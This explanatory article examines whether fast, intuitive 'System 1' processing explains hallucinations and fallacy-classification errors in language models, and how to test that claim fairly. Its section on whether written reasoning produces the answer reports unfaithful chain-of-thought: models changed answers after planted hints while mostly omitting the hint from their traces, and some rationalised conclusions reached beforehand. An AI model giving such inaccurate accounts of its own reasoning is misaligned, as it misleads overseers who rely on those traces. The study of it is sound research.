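# Fast and slow thinking as an explanation for hallucination and fallacy errors in language models

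## Fast and slow thinking, hallucination and fallacies explained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent facts and often mislabel the flaw in a bad argument. One explanation is that both errors occur because the models answer quickly and intuitively when the task calls for slow, deliberate thought.

The terms come from psychology, where "System 1" means fast, automatic thinking and "System 2" means slow, effortful thinking. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) attribute both hallucination and fallacy errors to the models' "default System 1 processing" and argue that reliable reasoning needs System 2. Their experiments test only how well models name fallacies, so the claim about hallucination rests on other work. If the explanation is right, prompting or training models to deliberate should reduce both kinds of error.

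### Two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into fast and slow kinds. The textbook version comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman took the labels System 1 and System 2 from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 covers whatever the mind does quickly and without trying. System 2 covers work that takes attention, such as a long calculation, and that people feel they choose to do.

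Kahneman contrasts looking at a photograph of an angry woman with calculating 17 × 24. Anyone who glances at the photograph sees at once that she is angry and expects her to say something unkind. With 17 × 24, most people can tell immediately that 123 is too small and 12,609 too large, but they cannot rule out 568 without doing the calculation. Reaching the answer, 408, takes a series of steps with intermediate results to hold in memory, and the effort widens the pupils and speeds up the heart.

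System 1 also includes recall that practice has made automatic, such as thinking of Paris when someone mentions the capital of France. Kahneman's examples of System 2 tasks include filling out a tax form, counting how often the letter "a" occurs on a page, and checking whether a complex logical argument is valid. The theory therefore treats hallucinations and fallacies differently, because System 1 normally recalls familiar facts well, while judging an argument is a standard System 2 task.

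Fast thinking constantly produces impressions, and people mostly accept them with little checking. This serves them well because most of the impressions are accurate. Slow thinking takes over when no quick answer comes, as with 17 × 24, or when something surprising happens. When a quick answer is wrong, slow thinking can catch the error only if something prompts the person to check.

The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem, the first item in a three-question test that *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball.

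The answer that first comes to mind, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. Setting that total equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

Frederick had several reasons for calling 10 cents the intuitive answer. It was the most common wrong answer, and people who got the problem right had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, while nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. Respondents did far better on a similar problem with no tempting wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (the bagel costs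 12). Across 3,428 respondents, most of them undergraduates, a third got none of the three questions right and 17 percent got all three.

As Frederick points out, noticing the error in the bat-and-ball problem nearly amounts to solving it, because the question contains everything a person needs. But reflection doesn't help someone work out a stranger's birthday if they have never learned the date.

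Some psychologists doubt that fast and slow thinking are separate systems, and Kahneman presents the two systems as shorthand that describes mental work without explaining it. That caution applies even more strongly to language models.

### How a language model answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the standard formula for the probability of a reply y to a prompt x, which written out is:

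p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁ is the first token of the reply, y₂ the second, and so on. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes through the model, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Each pass uses about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard.

A direct answer is a reply that a model gives without first writing out any reasoning. If its reply to the bat-and-ball problem begins with the price, the model has to compute that price in a single pass over the question. A chain of thought, also called a trace, is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. For the same problem, the model might call the ball's price x and the bat's price x + 1.00, then solve for x to get 5 cents. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use intermediate results much as a person uses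 notes on paper, and the work is spread over hundreds of passes.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that writing out the steps is clearly better than answering directly, in theory and in experiments. The weakness they describe is that a mistake in an early step stays in the text, and later steps build on it.

At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt. Developers later trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as early examples in *From System 1 to System 2*. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's customers pay for those tokens but can see only a summary of them.

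Most current reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. In the GPT-6 family, the levels run from "low" to "max", and some models add "none", which asks for a direct answer. The most natural way to test the System 1 explanation is to ask the same model the same question with and without reasoning, but not every model allows this. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, and Google Cloud documentation for two older Gemini models.

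| Model | Can a user switch the reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with effort at "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No, at any effort level |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Only through the programming interface, at "high" effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | In part: a setting in the programming interface removes the reasoning at the start of a reply but keeps it between uses of tools |
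| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |

The reasoning setting also doesn't always show whether the model reasoned. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes reasoning in Claude as adaptive, so the model may write a trace for one request and none for the next. It may answer a simple factual question directly even with reasoning switched on, and an instruction in the prompt can make reasoning more or less likely. Invented facts are easiest to see in answers to short factual questions, so a user could easily blame a wrong date on reasoning that never took place. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still put reasoning-like text into its answer when its reasoning budget is zero. A comparison of the two conditions therefore has to check the replies as well as the settings.

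### Hallucination in two senses

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source the user supplied. Papers use the word for both, but the difference matters a lot when choosing a remedy.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first sense, a false statement about the world. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with freely downloadable weights, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The prompt allowed abstention, meaning a reply such as "I don't know", but the model guessed each time.

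The second sense applies when the model works from a text, for instance to summarise it. Factual consistency is agreement between a text and the source or facts it is meant to report, and one wrong word can make a summary inconsistent. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an invented example in which the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in the source but in Rome in the summary.

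That summary is wrong in both senses, but a summary can be wrong in only one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that a model may add a statement that is accurate but has no basis in the source. If the source gives only the tower's location and the summary adds that it opened in 1889, the addition is true but is a hallucination in the second sense. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in its source is consistent with the source but false. A model's score on one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

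Many papers call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it adds something the source does not support, but Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world. Readers comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers should check how each paper defines the term.

The Eiffel Tower error resembles the bat-and-ball problem because the correct information is already in front of the model, and rechecking the source would expose the mistake. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Counting letters is on Kahneman's list of System 2 tasks, and an obvious way to do it is to write the word out letter by letter.

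The birthday is different because the date has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store whatever facts the model has. If the weights contain the date but a direct answer misses it, a chain of thought might help the model recall it. If they don't, the model can only look the date up or abstain. Similarly, Ji and colleagues find that giving a model retrieved documents reduces factual errors but does little for its reasoning.

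### Fallacies, and the difference between spotting and naming them

A fallacy is an argument whose flawed reasoning keeps it from supporting its conclusion, though people often find it persuasive anyway. Formal fallacies have a flaw in their logical form. For example, "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" fails because something else could have wet the street, and arguments of the same form fail whatever their subject. Informal fallacies, such as the appeal to authority, are harder to judge because they depend on content and context.

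If the engineers who inspected a bridge report that it can carry a 40-tonne lorry, it is probably safe to drive one across. This argument is sound because the engineers know the subject and examined this bridge, so their word is a good reason to believe the conclusion, though not proof of it. An argument with the same form and almost the same words is fallacious if the claim comes from a famous footballer instead, because being good at football is no reason to trust someone about bridges.

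Philosophers call such a shared pattern an argumentation scheme, meaning a common form of everyday argument that people can use well or badly. Telling good uses from bad takes some knowledge of the world as well as logic. If the argument gave only the speaker's name, a reader would have to know whether the speaker was an engineer or a footballer. Sensible people may disagree about some cases, such as an engineer whose employer built the bridge. A model can thus misjudge an appeal to authority because it reasoned carelessly or because it lacked a fact about the authority.

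Fallacy detection is deciding whether an argument is fallacious. Given the two bridge arguments, a model passes if it accepts the engineers' and rejects the footballer's. Fallacy classification is naming which fallacy an argument commits. The model is given only the footballer's argument, is told that it is fallacious, and has to choose "appeal to false authority" from a list of names.

Wang and colleagues ran a classification test in this sense. They took one example statement of each of 232 fallacies and gave the models descriptions of all 232 to choose from. Random guessing would be right about once in 232 tries on this test, but about half the time on a detection test with equal numbers of sound and fallacious arguments, so percentages from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

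Telling similar fallacies apart is largely a separate skill from spotting bad arguments. In the first round of tests by Wang and colleagues, the models often confused contextomy with the accent fallacy. Contextomy changes the meaning of a quotation by altering its context, as when a poster takes the single word "brilliant" from a review that called the film a brilliant waste of two hours. The accent fallacy changes the meaning by stressing particular words. A model that confuses the two may still recognise that the quotation is misleading. Conversely, a model could classify fallacies well without being able to recognise a sound argument. Every statement in the test contained a fallacy, so a model that found fault with every argument would not lose marks for it.

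## Turning the claim into something that can be tested

Wang and colleagues support their claim about System 1 by citing Kahneman's book, which is about people, and a survey of models by Li and colleagues. The survey likens ordinary models such as GPT-4o to System 1 and reasoning models to System 2, and it points to the success of reasoning models in mathematics and coding. That success doesn't show that fast thinking makes a model invent a birthday or mislabel a fallacy.

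Other researchers make similar claims about other errors. Ji and colleagues report that models cope badly with unfamiliar inputs and complex tasks, and they attribute this to System 1 thinking. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that models usually generate text without deliberating, which often makes replies inaccurate. But they also attribute hallucination to training data, model design and training methods, and accept that it can't be eliminated completely. They expect deliberation to help because models often get facts wrong that their weights contain, so their argument doesn't cover facts that a model never learned.

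Dual-process theory is popular among AI researchers. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,006 papers on language models that cited psychology, taken from leading AI conferences and one journal. Dual-process theory drew 236 citations in measurement and decision-making, more than any other theory in that area, and 103 in social cognition. The counts are rough because a language model, GPT-4.1, decided which psychology papers concerned which theory. They also measure only how often researchers cite the theory, and a paper can cite it without testing it.

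### What counts as fast

Testing the claim requires a rule for deciding which replies are System 1, and researchers use different rules. Ji and colleagues call a model System 1 if it answers without showing intermediate steps, "weak" System 2 if it uses a chain of thought, and strong System 2 only if it also samples several answers, corrects itself or searches through alternative lines of reasoning. Li and colleagues sort by model, and they liken GPT-4o to System 1 even though they credit such models with chain-of-thought abilities.

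Cheng and colleagues associate System 2 mainly with tree search. In their version, the model drafts several possible next sentences, a second model scores them, and the search continues from the most promising one. They describe chain of thought as an early System 2 method in one passage and as still fast in another. Roitman, by contrast, counts every large language model as System 2 because it writes one token at a time. He reserves "System 1" for programs that return a decision in a single pass, such as a spam filter that outputs a probability.

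The table applies each rule to the same model, GPT-4o.

| Source | GPT-4o answers directly | GPT-4o reasons step by step on request |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | System 1 | Weak System 2 |
| Li and colleagues | System 1 | System 1, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model |
| Cheng and colleagues | System 1 | Fast in one passage, System 2 in another |
| Roitman | System 2 | System 2 |

A finding that "System 2 reduces hallucination" could mean that step-by-step prompts, reasoning models, or tree search reduce it. The easiest test for System 2 is whether the model wrote out reasoning before its answer, which anyone can check in the reply.

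Some rules make the claim true by definition. Cheng and colleagues train a model to decide whether a question needs slow thinking. They have a language model answer each training question directly, then label the question as suitable for System 1 if the answer is right and as needing System 2 if it is wrong. This is a sensible way to save computing time. But if "needs System 2" just means that the direct answer was wrong, then every wrong direct answer counts as a lack of System 2, whatever caused it. A question about a stranger's birthday would get that label even if the date were missing from the weights and no amount of thinking could produce it.

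### Three readings of the claim

Someone who attributes an error to System 1 may mean that the model answered without writing out any reasoning, that the error resembles the errors of human intuition, or that reasoning would have prevented it. Each claim needs its own test, and only the third is about cause.

The label "System 1" only describes how the model replied, so a reader can check it by looking for a reasoning trace. If a model writes 800 tokens of reasoning and then invents a date, the label is wrong for that error. The label alone doesn't predict how often direct answers are wrong or whether reasoning would improve them.

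The resemblance reading predicts that models go wrong where people's intuition goes wrong, and in the same way. On the bat-and-ball problem, a model's wrong answers should mostly be 10 cents, and it should do much better on the banana-and-bagel problem, which has no tempting wrong answer. The reading fails if the model does just as badly when there is no tempting answer, or if its wrong answers are scattered. Invented birthdays look like a poor fit, because people who have never learned a stranger's birthday don't usually have a date come to mind.

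If fast thinking causes hallucination and fallacy errors, the same model should make fewer of them when it deliberates. The claim fails if the error rate stays the same or rises in a test large enough to detect a useful improvement. The two types of error need separate tests because the explanation may hold for only one of them.

The same error can fit one of these readings but not another. Suppose a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" when it answers directly but counts them correctly when it spells the word out. Reasoning prevents this error, but few literate adults would make it. Now suppose a model repeats a popular myth and, when it reasons, writes a page in support of it. Many people make the same error, yet reasoning doesn't remove it.

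The causal reading matters most for choosing a remedy, because it predicts what more reasoning will do. Wang and colleagues report one result that counts against it. To check whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 because it was about a year older, they also tested o4-mini, a newer OpenAI model. Its results were almost identical to GPT-4o's. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, a lack of deliberation doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's errors. This evidence is weak, though, because the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and the prompts told both to work through a procedure.

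### Whether people have two systems

Many psychologists doubt that people have two systems. Keren and Schul, whose criticism Roitman summarises, object that the textbook features of each system, such as System 1's speed and automaticity, don't reliably occur together. A process can be slow but automatic, or fast but deliberate, as when a chess master chooses a move within a second. Melnikoff and Bargh raised a similar objection in 2018.

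Others think a simpler account fits the evidence. Osman argues that a single system whose processing varies by degree would explain the results equally well. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, which differ in how complex they are and how easily they come to mind. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) summarises a related criticism by Newell, Lagnado and Shanks, who argue that a task may take people longer simply because it needs more processing, not a different kind.

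Defenders of the theory have replied by changing how the two kinds of thinking interact. In the default-interventionist account, fast thinking supplies an answer and slow thinking steps in only when it detects a problem. Newell, Lagnado and Shanks point out that detecting a problem already takes some analysis, so slow thinking can't be inactive until then. Both processes could instead always run in parallel, but that would waste effort whenever they agree. De Neys and Glumicic proposed a compromise in which a light check always runs and deeper analysis starts only when the check finds a conflict.

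Experiments give this compromise some support. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) describe how people can often sense a logical contradiction without working through it. They take this as a sign that the two processes compete and don't simply take turns. Brain scans haven't settled the matter. A 2024 meta-analysis linked a network in the front of the brain to the tasks that dual-process researchers use, but couldn't clearly separate the two ways of thinking. Some psychologists now prefer to speak of two types of processing, or two clusters of features, instead of two systems.

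Fast thinking is not the same as error. Gigerenzer argues that simple rules of thumb can match or beat careful calculation in situations that suit them. Practice also turns slow skills into fast ones. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) write in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people who learned formal logic at school may apply its rules without effort. Most quick answers are right, so a model's speed doesn't explain why a particular answer was wrong.

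Ashton and Franklin warn that describing an algorithm in terms of System 1 and System 2 gives it no scientific validity. The design should be judged by whether it works better. They add that computer scientists have an advantage over psychologists, because they can see and control how an algorithm reaches its decisions. Psychologists can only encourage intuition indirectly, for example by hurrying people or giving them digits to memorise, while a developer can switch a model's reasoning off. Developers can therefore test the causal reading without waiting for psychologists to agree.

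The single-system view may suit language models better. Leibo and colleagues describe fast thinking as a short chain of thought, or none, and slow thinking as a long one from the same network. When the bat-and-ball problem ends with "Answer:", the network may give a high probability both to "10 cents" and to the opening of a step-by-step solution. They suggest that this split corresponds to a person's sense of conflict, and that deliberating is a learned habit for resolving it. If so, errors should change gradually as a model writes more reasoning, and a test should include several effort settings as well as "on" and "off". More reasoning may not always reduce errors, since Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of thought made models' answers worse.

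### How the theory explains human fallacies

A separate argument links System 1 to fallacies in people. According to *Think Twice* (2014), a conference paper on argumentation, a fallacy occurs when someone replaces a hard question with an easy one without good reason. In the paper's example of a causal fallacy, a computer worked fine until its owner installed a Windows update, and then it crashed. Properly answering whether the update caused the crash would take an experiment. An owner who is thinking fast can immediately say that the crash came after the update, and commits the fallacy by treating this as proof that the update caused it.

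Similarly, a student may ask a lecturer to extend a deadline because the student's dog has died. The lecturer will find it hard to establish whether the student meets the general criteria, but can feel sorry for the student without effort.

*Think Twice* lists four ways in which this goes wrong, using research by Stanovich and others:

- Slow thinking never checks the quick answer. This is what happens when people say that the ball costs 10 cents.
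- Slow thinking notices the problem but doesn't overrule the quick answer. In one experiment, people won if they drew a red jelly bean, either from a bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or from a bowl with 8 in 100. The small bowl gives better odds, 10 percent against 8, but 82 percent of people chose the large one at least once in five draws.
- The person lacks the rule needed to check. Researchers asked medical staff and students about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and 1 sick one would test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of disease. Only 18 percent of respondents got this right.
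- Slow thinking uses a bad rule. Overconfident investors may analyse carefully which share to sell and which to buy without asking whether they gain from trading at all. The more they think, the more confident they become.

Only the first two are failures to use what the person knows. If a model's fallacy errors arise in a similar way, letting it reason may fix a missing check. If a rule is missing, the model needs to be given information, such as a definition of the fallacy. A bad rule may do more damage the longer the model reasons, because the model will write more steps in support of a wrong conclusion.

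The argument has two gaps as an explanation for models' errors. *Think Twice* applies the theory to examples and reports no new experiment on fallacies. It also explains why people accept bad arguments, which is a matter of detecting fallacies, whereas Wang and colleagues tested only classifying them. A lecturer swayed by the dead dog may not know that textbooks call this an appeal to pity, and someone who knows the name may still grant the extension.

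### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The most important difference is that a model writes its reasoning with the same weights it uses to answer directly. In dual-process theory, slow thinking can catch a mistake because it works differently from fast thinking. But if a model's weights contain a false date, the date can turn up in the reasoning as easily as in the answer. Cheng and colleagues add a scorer to their tree search, which comes closer to an independent check, but they train it from the same base model, so it may share some of the same mistakes.

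People also think harder when something surprises them. A model with its reasoning switched off can't start a separate reasoning trace, however hard the question is. If it answers directly by "default", as Wang and colleagues put it, that may be because a developer or user chose that setting.

Speed also means something different for a language model. A one-word reply and a 2,000-token essay both count as direct answers if no reasoning comes before them, although the essay takes far longer and its later sentences can build on its earlier ones. The order of the text matters more than its length. A model asked to name a fallacy and then explain it has to choose the name before it writes any explanation. If the prompt asks for the explanation first, the explanation works as a chain of thought, even with the reasoning setting off.

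### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test of the causal claim compares the same weights with and without reasoning. This rules out the most common confound, differences in training, which could explain any gap between GPT-4o and o4-mini or between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families, using 15 small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. But the reasoning and ordinary versions still had different training, so the results can't show what would happen if a user switched on reasoning in a single model.

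Researchers can compare direct and reasoned answers from the same model if it has a reasoning switch, as GPT-6 Sol does. But developers may have trained such a model mainly to answer after reasoning, so its direct answers could be worse than those of a model built to answer directly. The comparison would then overstate how much answering fast increases errors in ordinary models.

Everything else should stay the same, including the wording of the question and the random settings. Web search should be off in both conditions, because otherwise a model might look up a fact while it reasons, and the improvement would then come from the search. The settings aren't always reliable, so the tester should also check a sample of replies.

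The model also needs enough tokens to finish. If a token limit cuts the reasoning off before the answer, a strict scorer will count the reply as wrong and make deliberation look harmful. Dropping such replies makes deliberation look too good, because the questions that take the longest are often the hardest. The tester should raise the limit until very few replies are cut off and report how many still are.

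Tests of hallucination need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions directly and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. With reasoning, it gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Its accuracy is 40 percent both times, so a table showing only accuracy would not show that reasoning halved the number of false statements. Reasoning can also increase false statements, if it leads a model to guess confidently where it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

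It also helps to include a condition in which the model decides how much to think, because a test that only turns thinking on or off can't show whether choosing between the two works better. *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) describes a model for images and text that can answer quickly or reason at length. The researchers tested it on questions that all included the option "None of the above", so it sometimes had to reject every suggested answer. It hallucinated less than the competing models, and the researchers concluded that having two modes works better than encouraging long reasoning on every question.

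Finally, the tester should compare the two answers to each question, because differences in difficulty between questions can hide the effect of reasoning. A model's answers also vary between runs, so it is best to ask each question several times in both conditions.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 fallacy questions, each with one right answer, and gets these results. The numbers are invented.

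| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| Wrong when answering directly | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

The model's accuracy is 52.5 percent (105/200) when it answers directly and 62.5 percent (125/200) when it reasons, an improvement of 10 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether this difference could be due to chance. It uses only the 50 questions whose results changed, because the 150 on which the two conditions agree don't favour either one. If reasoning made no difference, each of the 50 would be equally likely to improve or get worse, so about 25 would go each way. Instead, 35 improved and 15 got worse. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 0.7 percent of the time, so reasoning probably did help.

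The size of the improvement is less certain. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)²/200) / 200 = √48 / 200 ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore roughly 3 to 17 points. If the tester had lost track of which answers belonged together and treated the results as two separate groups of 200, the interval would have run from about 0.4 to 20 points, and the evidence would have looked much weaker.

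The table also shows how many of the errors fast thinking could explain. The model got 95 questions wrong when it answered directly. Reasoning fixed 35 of them, or 37 percent, and left 60 wrong. It also turned 15 right answers wrong. So even though the test result is clearly positive, fast thinking can't be the main explanation for this model's errors.

Some of the 50 changes may be random, because the model might have changed its answer anyway. To find out, the tester can run the direct condition twice and compare the two runs. If 10 answers improve and 10 get worse between those runs, many of the 15 answers that got worse with reasoning are probably noise, and so are some of the 35 that reasoning seemed to fix.

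The confidence interval also matters when the result is not statistically significant. An interval from −8 to +10 points would mean the test was too small to support much of a conclusion, while an interval from −2 to +1 would be evidence that reasoning hardly affects accuracy on these questions.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A fair comparison can show that a model does better with reasoning switched on, but not that the model reached its answer through the steps in the trace. The model may settle on an answer early, perhaps while it processes the question, and then write steps that lead to it. Generating the extra text also gives the model more computation, so accuracy could rise even if the written steps don't describe that computation.

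People do something similar in a logic puzzle studied by Wason and Evans, in which they choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people get it wrong. Roitman recounts that superficial features of the puzzle often led people to their choice, and they came up with reasons for it afterwards.

A model's description of its own thinking is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 "admitted" that its first classifications often came from intuitive pattern recognition rather than from following the instructions. That fits the System 1 explanation, but the admission is also generated text, and the model may have produced it because it is a plausible thing to write about a mistake.

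Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. When Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39 percent.

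Nyandwi and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem without hints. They collected 15,282 replies on six tests of reasoning and knowledge, and had GPT-4o label each one. One label marked reasoning that seemed to work backwards from the answer, and another marked "lucky guesses", which were right answers with wrong reasoning. If we measure only accuracy, we count lucky guesses as successes for deliberation.

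They also found that careful-looking text doesn't guarantee a right answer. Depending on the test, the reasoning models expressed doubt in 25 to 85 percent of replies, against 4 to 28 percent for the ordinary models. But among the text-only models, replies that expressed doubt were right about 14 percentage points less often than replies that didn't. Models may express more doubt on hard questions, so this doesn't show that doubt causes errors. When the researchers had one small model answer the same mathematics problems eight times each, replies with and without doubt were about equally accurate when the model used reasoning. Replies that corrected an earlier step were right about 27 percentage points more often than those that didn't.

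The benefit of reasoning also depended on the task. In replies where GPT-4o had found at least one flaw, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 41 percent of the time on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 18 percent for the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning that is closer to judging arguments, the ordinary models did better, with 25 percent compared with 11 percent for the reasoning models.

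GPT-4o assigned these labels from the text alone, so they can't show whether a sensible trace led to the answer. It also had the correct answer to each question, which may have made the reasoning behind right answers look better. The researchers checked 120 replies by hand and agreed with 95 percent of GPT-4o's decisions on six of the main labels, but that confirms only that people interpreting the text would mostly choose the same labels.

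A more direct test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Researchers can cut the reasoning short, replace it with meaningless text or insert a mistake. In the bat-and-ball problem, a correct trace reaches the line 2x = 0.10, which makes the ball 5 cents. If a researcher changes the line to 2x = 0.30 and has the model continue, an answer of 15 cents would show that the model was using its written steps. If the model still answers 5 cents without mentioning the change, it did not get the answer from the altered line.

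## Checking whether the errors look like human intuitive errors

If a model's errors resemble those of human intuition, its wrong answers should mostly be the ones that tempt people. To test this, researchers write questions with a particular wrong answer that quickly comes to people's minds, and count how often a model gives that answer rather than another wrong one. Counting all wrong answers together wouldn't be enough, because a model that guesses at random also gets questions wrong.

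### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 150 questions modeled on the three in Frederick's test, 50 of each kind. In one variant of the bat-and-ball problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera seems to cost 40 cents, but it costs 20 cents. For a total T and a difference D, the tempting answer is T − D and the correct one is (T − D)/2, so an answer such as 60 cents is wrong but not tempting.

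The other two kinds work the same way. If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, then 4 people also take 7 hours to tailor 4 jackets, but 4 hours fits the pattern of the numbers. If a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full on day 59, but many people halve 60 and say day 30. The researchers sorted each reply as correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) or atypical (any other wrong answer).

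A model can answer a question correctly without reasoning correctly. Two small early models, GPT-3-babbage and GPT-3-curie, each got 15 percent of the questions right, almost all of them jacket questions. These models tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the question, and in the jacket question that number, 7, is also the correct answer.

A good test also includes control questions to which the quick answer is right, because a model could otherwise do well just by avoiding obvious answers. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) included such controls in its test of a system called Jev. Each question had four options: the correct answer, the tempting one and two other wrong ones. Jev chose the correct answer on 99 percent of the trick questions and the tempting one on 1 percent, and it got 96 percent of the controls right. But multiple choice is easier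 than an open question, because Jev could check each option against the conditions in the question.

On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, a model that errs at random will pick the intuitively tempting one in a third of its errors, so only a clearly higher share suggests that its errors resemble human intuitive ones.

### What GPT-3 and its successors did

Hagendorff and colleagues gave their questions to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and to 455 people. The earliest models mostly gave atypical replies, such as "a lot". As the models got larger and understood the questions better, intuitive errors replaced these replies and made up 70 to 90 percent of answers from the largest GPT-3 models. People made intuitive errors 55 percent of the time.

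The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply. GPT-3-davinci-003 was the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT-3.5.

| Who answered, and how | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, answering directly | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, free to reason | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| GPT-4, free to reason | 95 | 0 | 5 |
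| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 | 2 |

Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra made it write out its reasoning every time. Human-like intuitive errors fell by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 23 points, because the model often set up or carried out the algebra badly.

GPT-4 gives the fairest comparison, since the same model answered with and without written reasoning. Without it, GPT-4 made intuitive errors that it otherwise avoided, as the System 1 explanation predicts. But it still got 88 percent right, far more than people did, so answering directly was not enough to produce the error. ChatGPT-3.5 got about as many right either way.

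Direct answers also improved without deliberation. When the researchers put two solved examples before each jacket question, GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on those questions rose from 2 to 92 percent. On the bat-and-ball questions, it took about 30 examples to raise accuracy from 0 to 78 percent.

A second set of questions, called semantic illusions, comes closer to hallucination because each contains a false assumption. One question was which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The tempting reply is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. When a model gave the tempting reply, the researchers asked it separately where the church was. They counted the error as intuitive only if the model answered correctly, since otherwise it lacked the fact needed to detect the mistake.

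GPT-3-davinci-003 made the intuitive error on 72 percent of these questions, and people made it on 64 percent. Asking the model to check the question for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18 to 54 percent. GPT-4 got 88 percent right without writing out any reasoning. These questions test whether a model notices a false statement, but not whether it invents one, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

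### Predicting human fallacies with a theory

On some logic problems, newer models still make errors that people make. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) used the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") to predict these errors. According to the theory, people treat an either-or statement as a question with several possible answers, and use the next piece of information to pick the answer that fits best. This saves effort but can discard an answer that is still possible.

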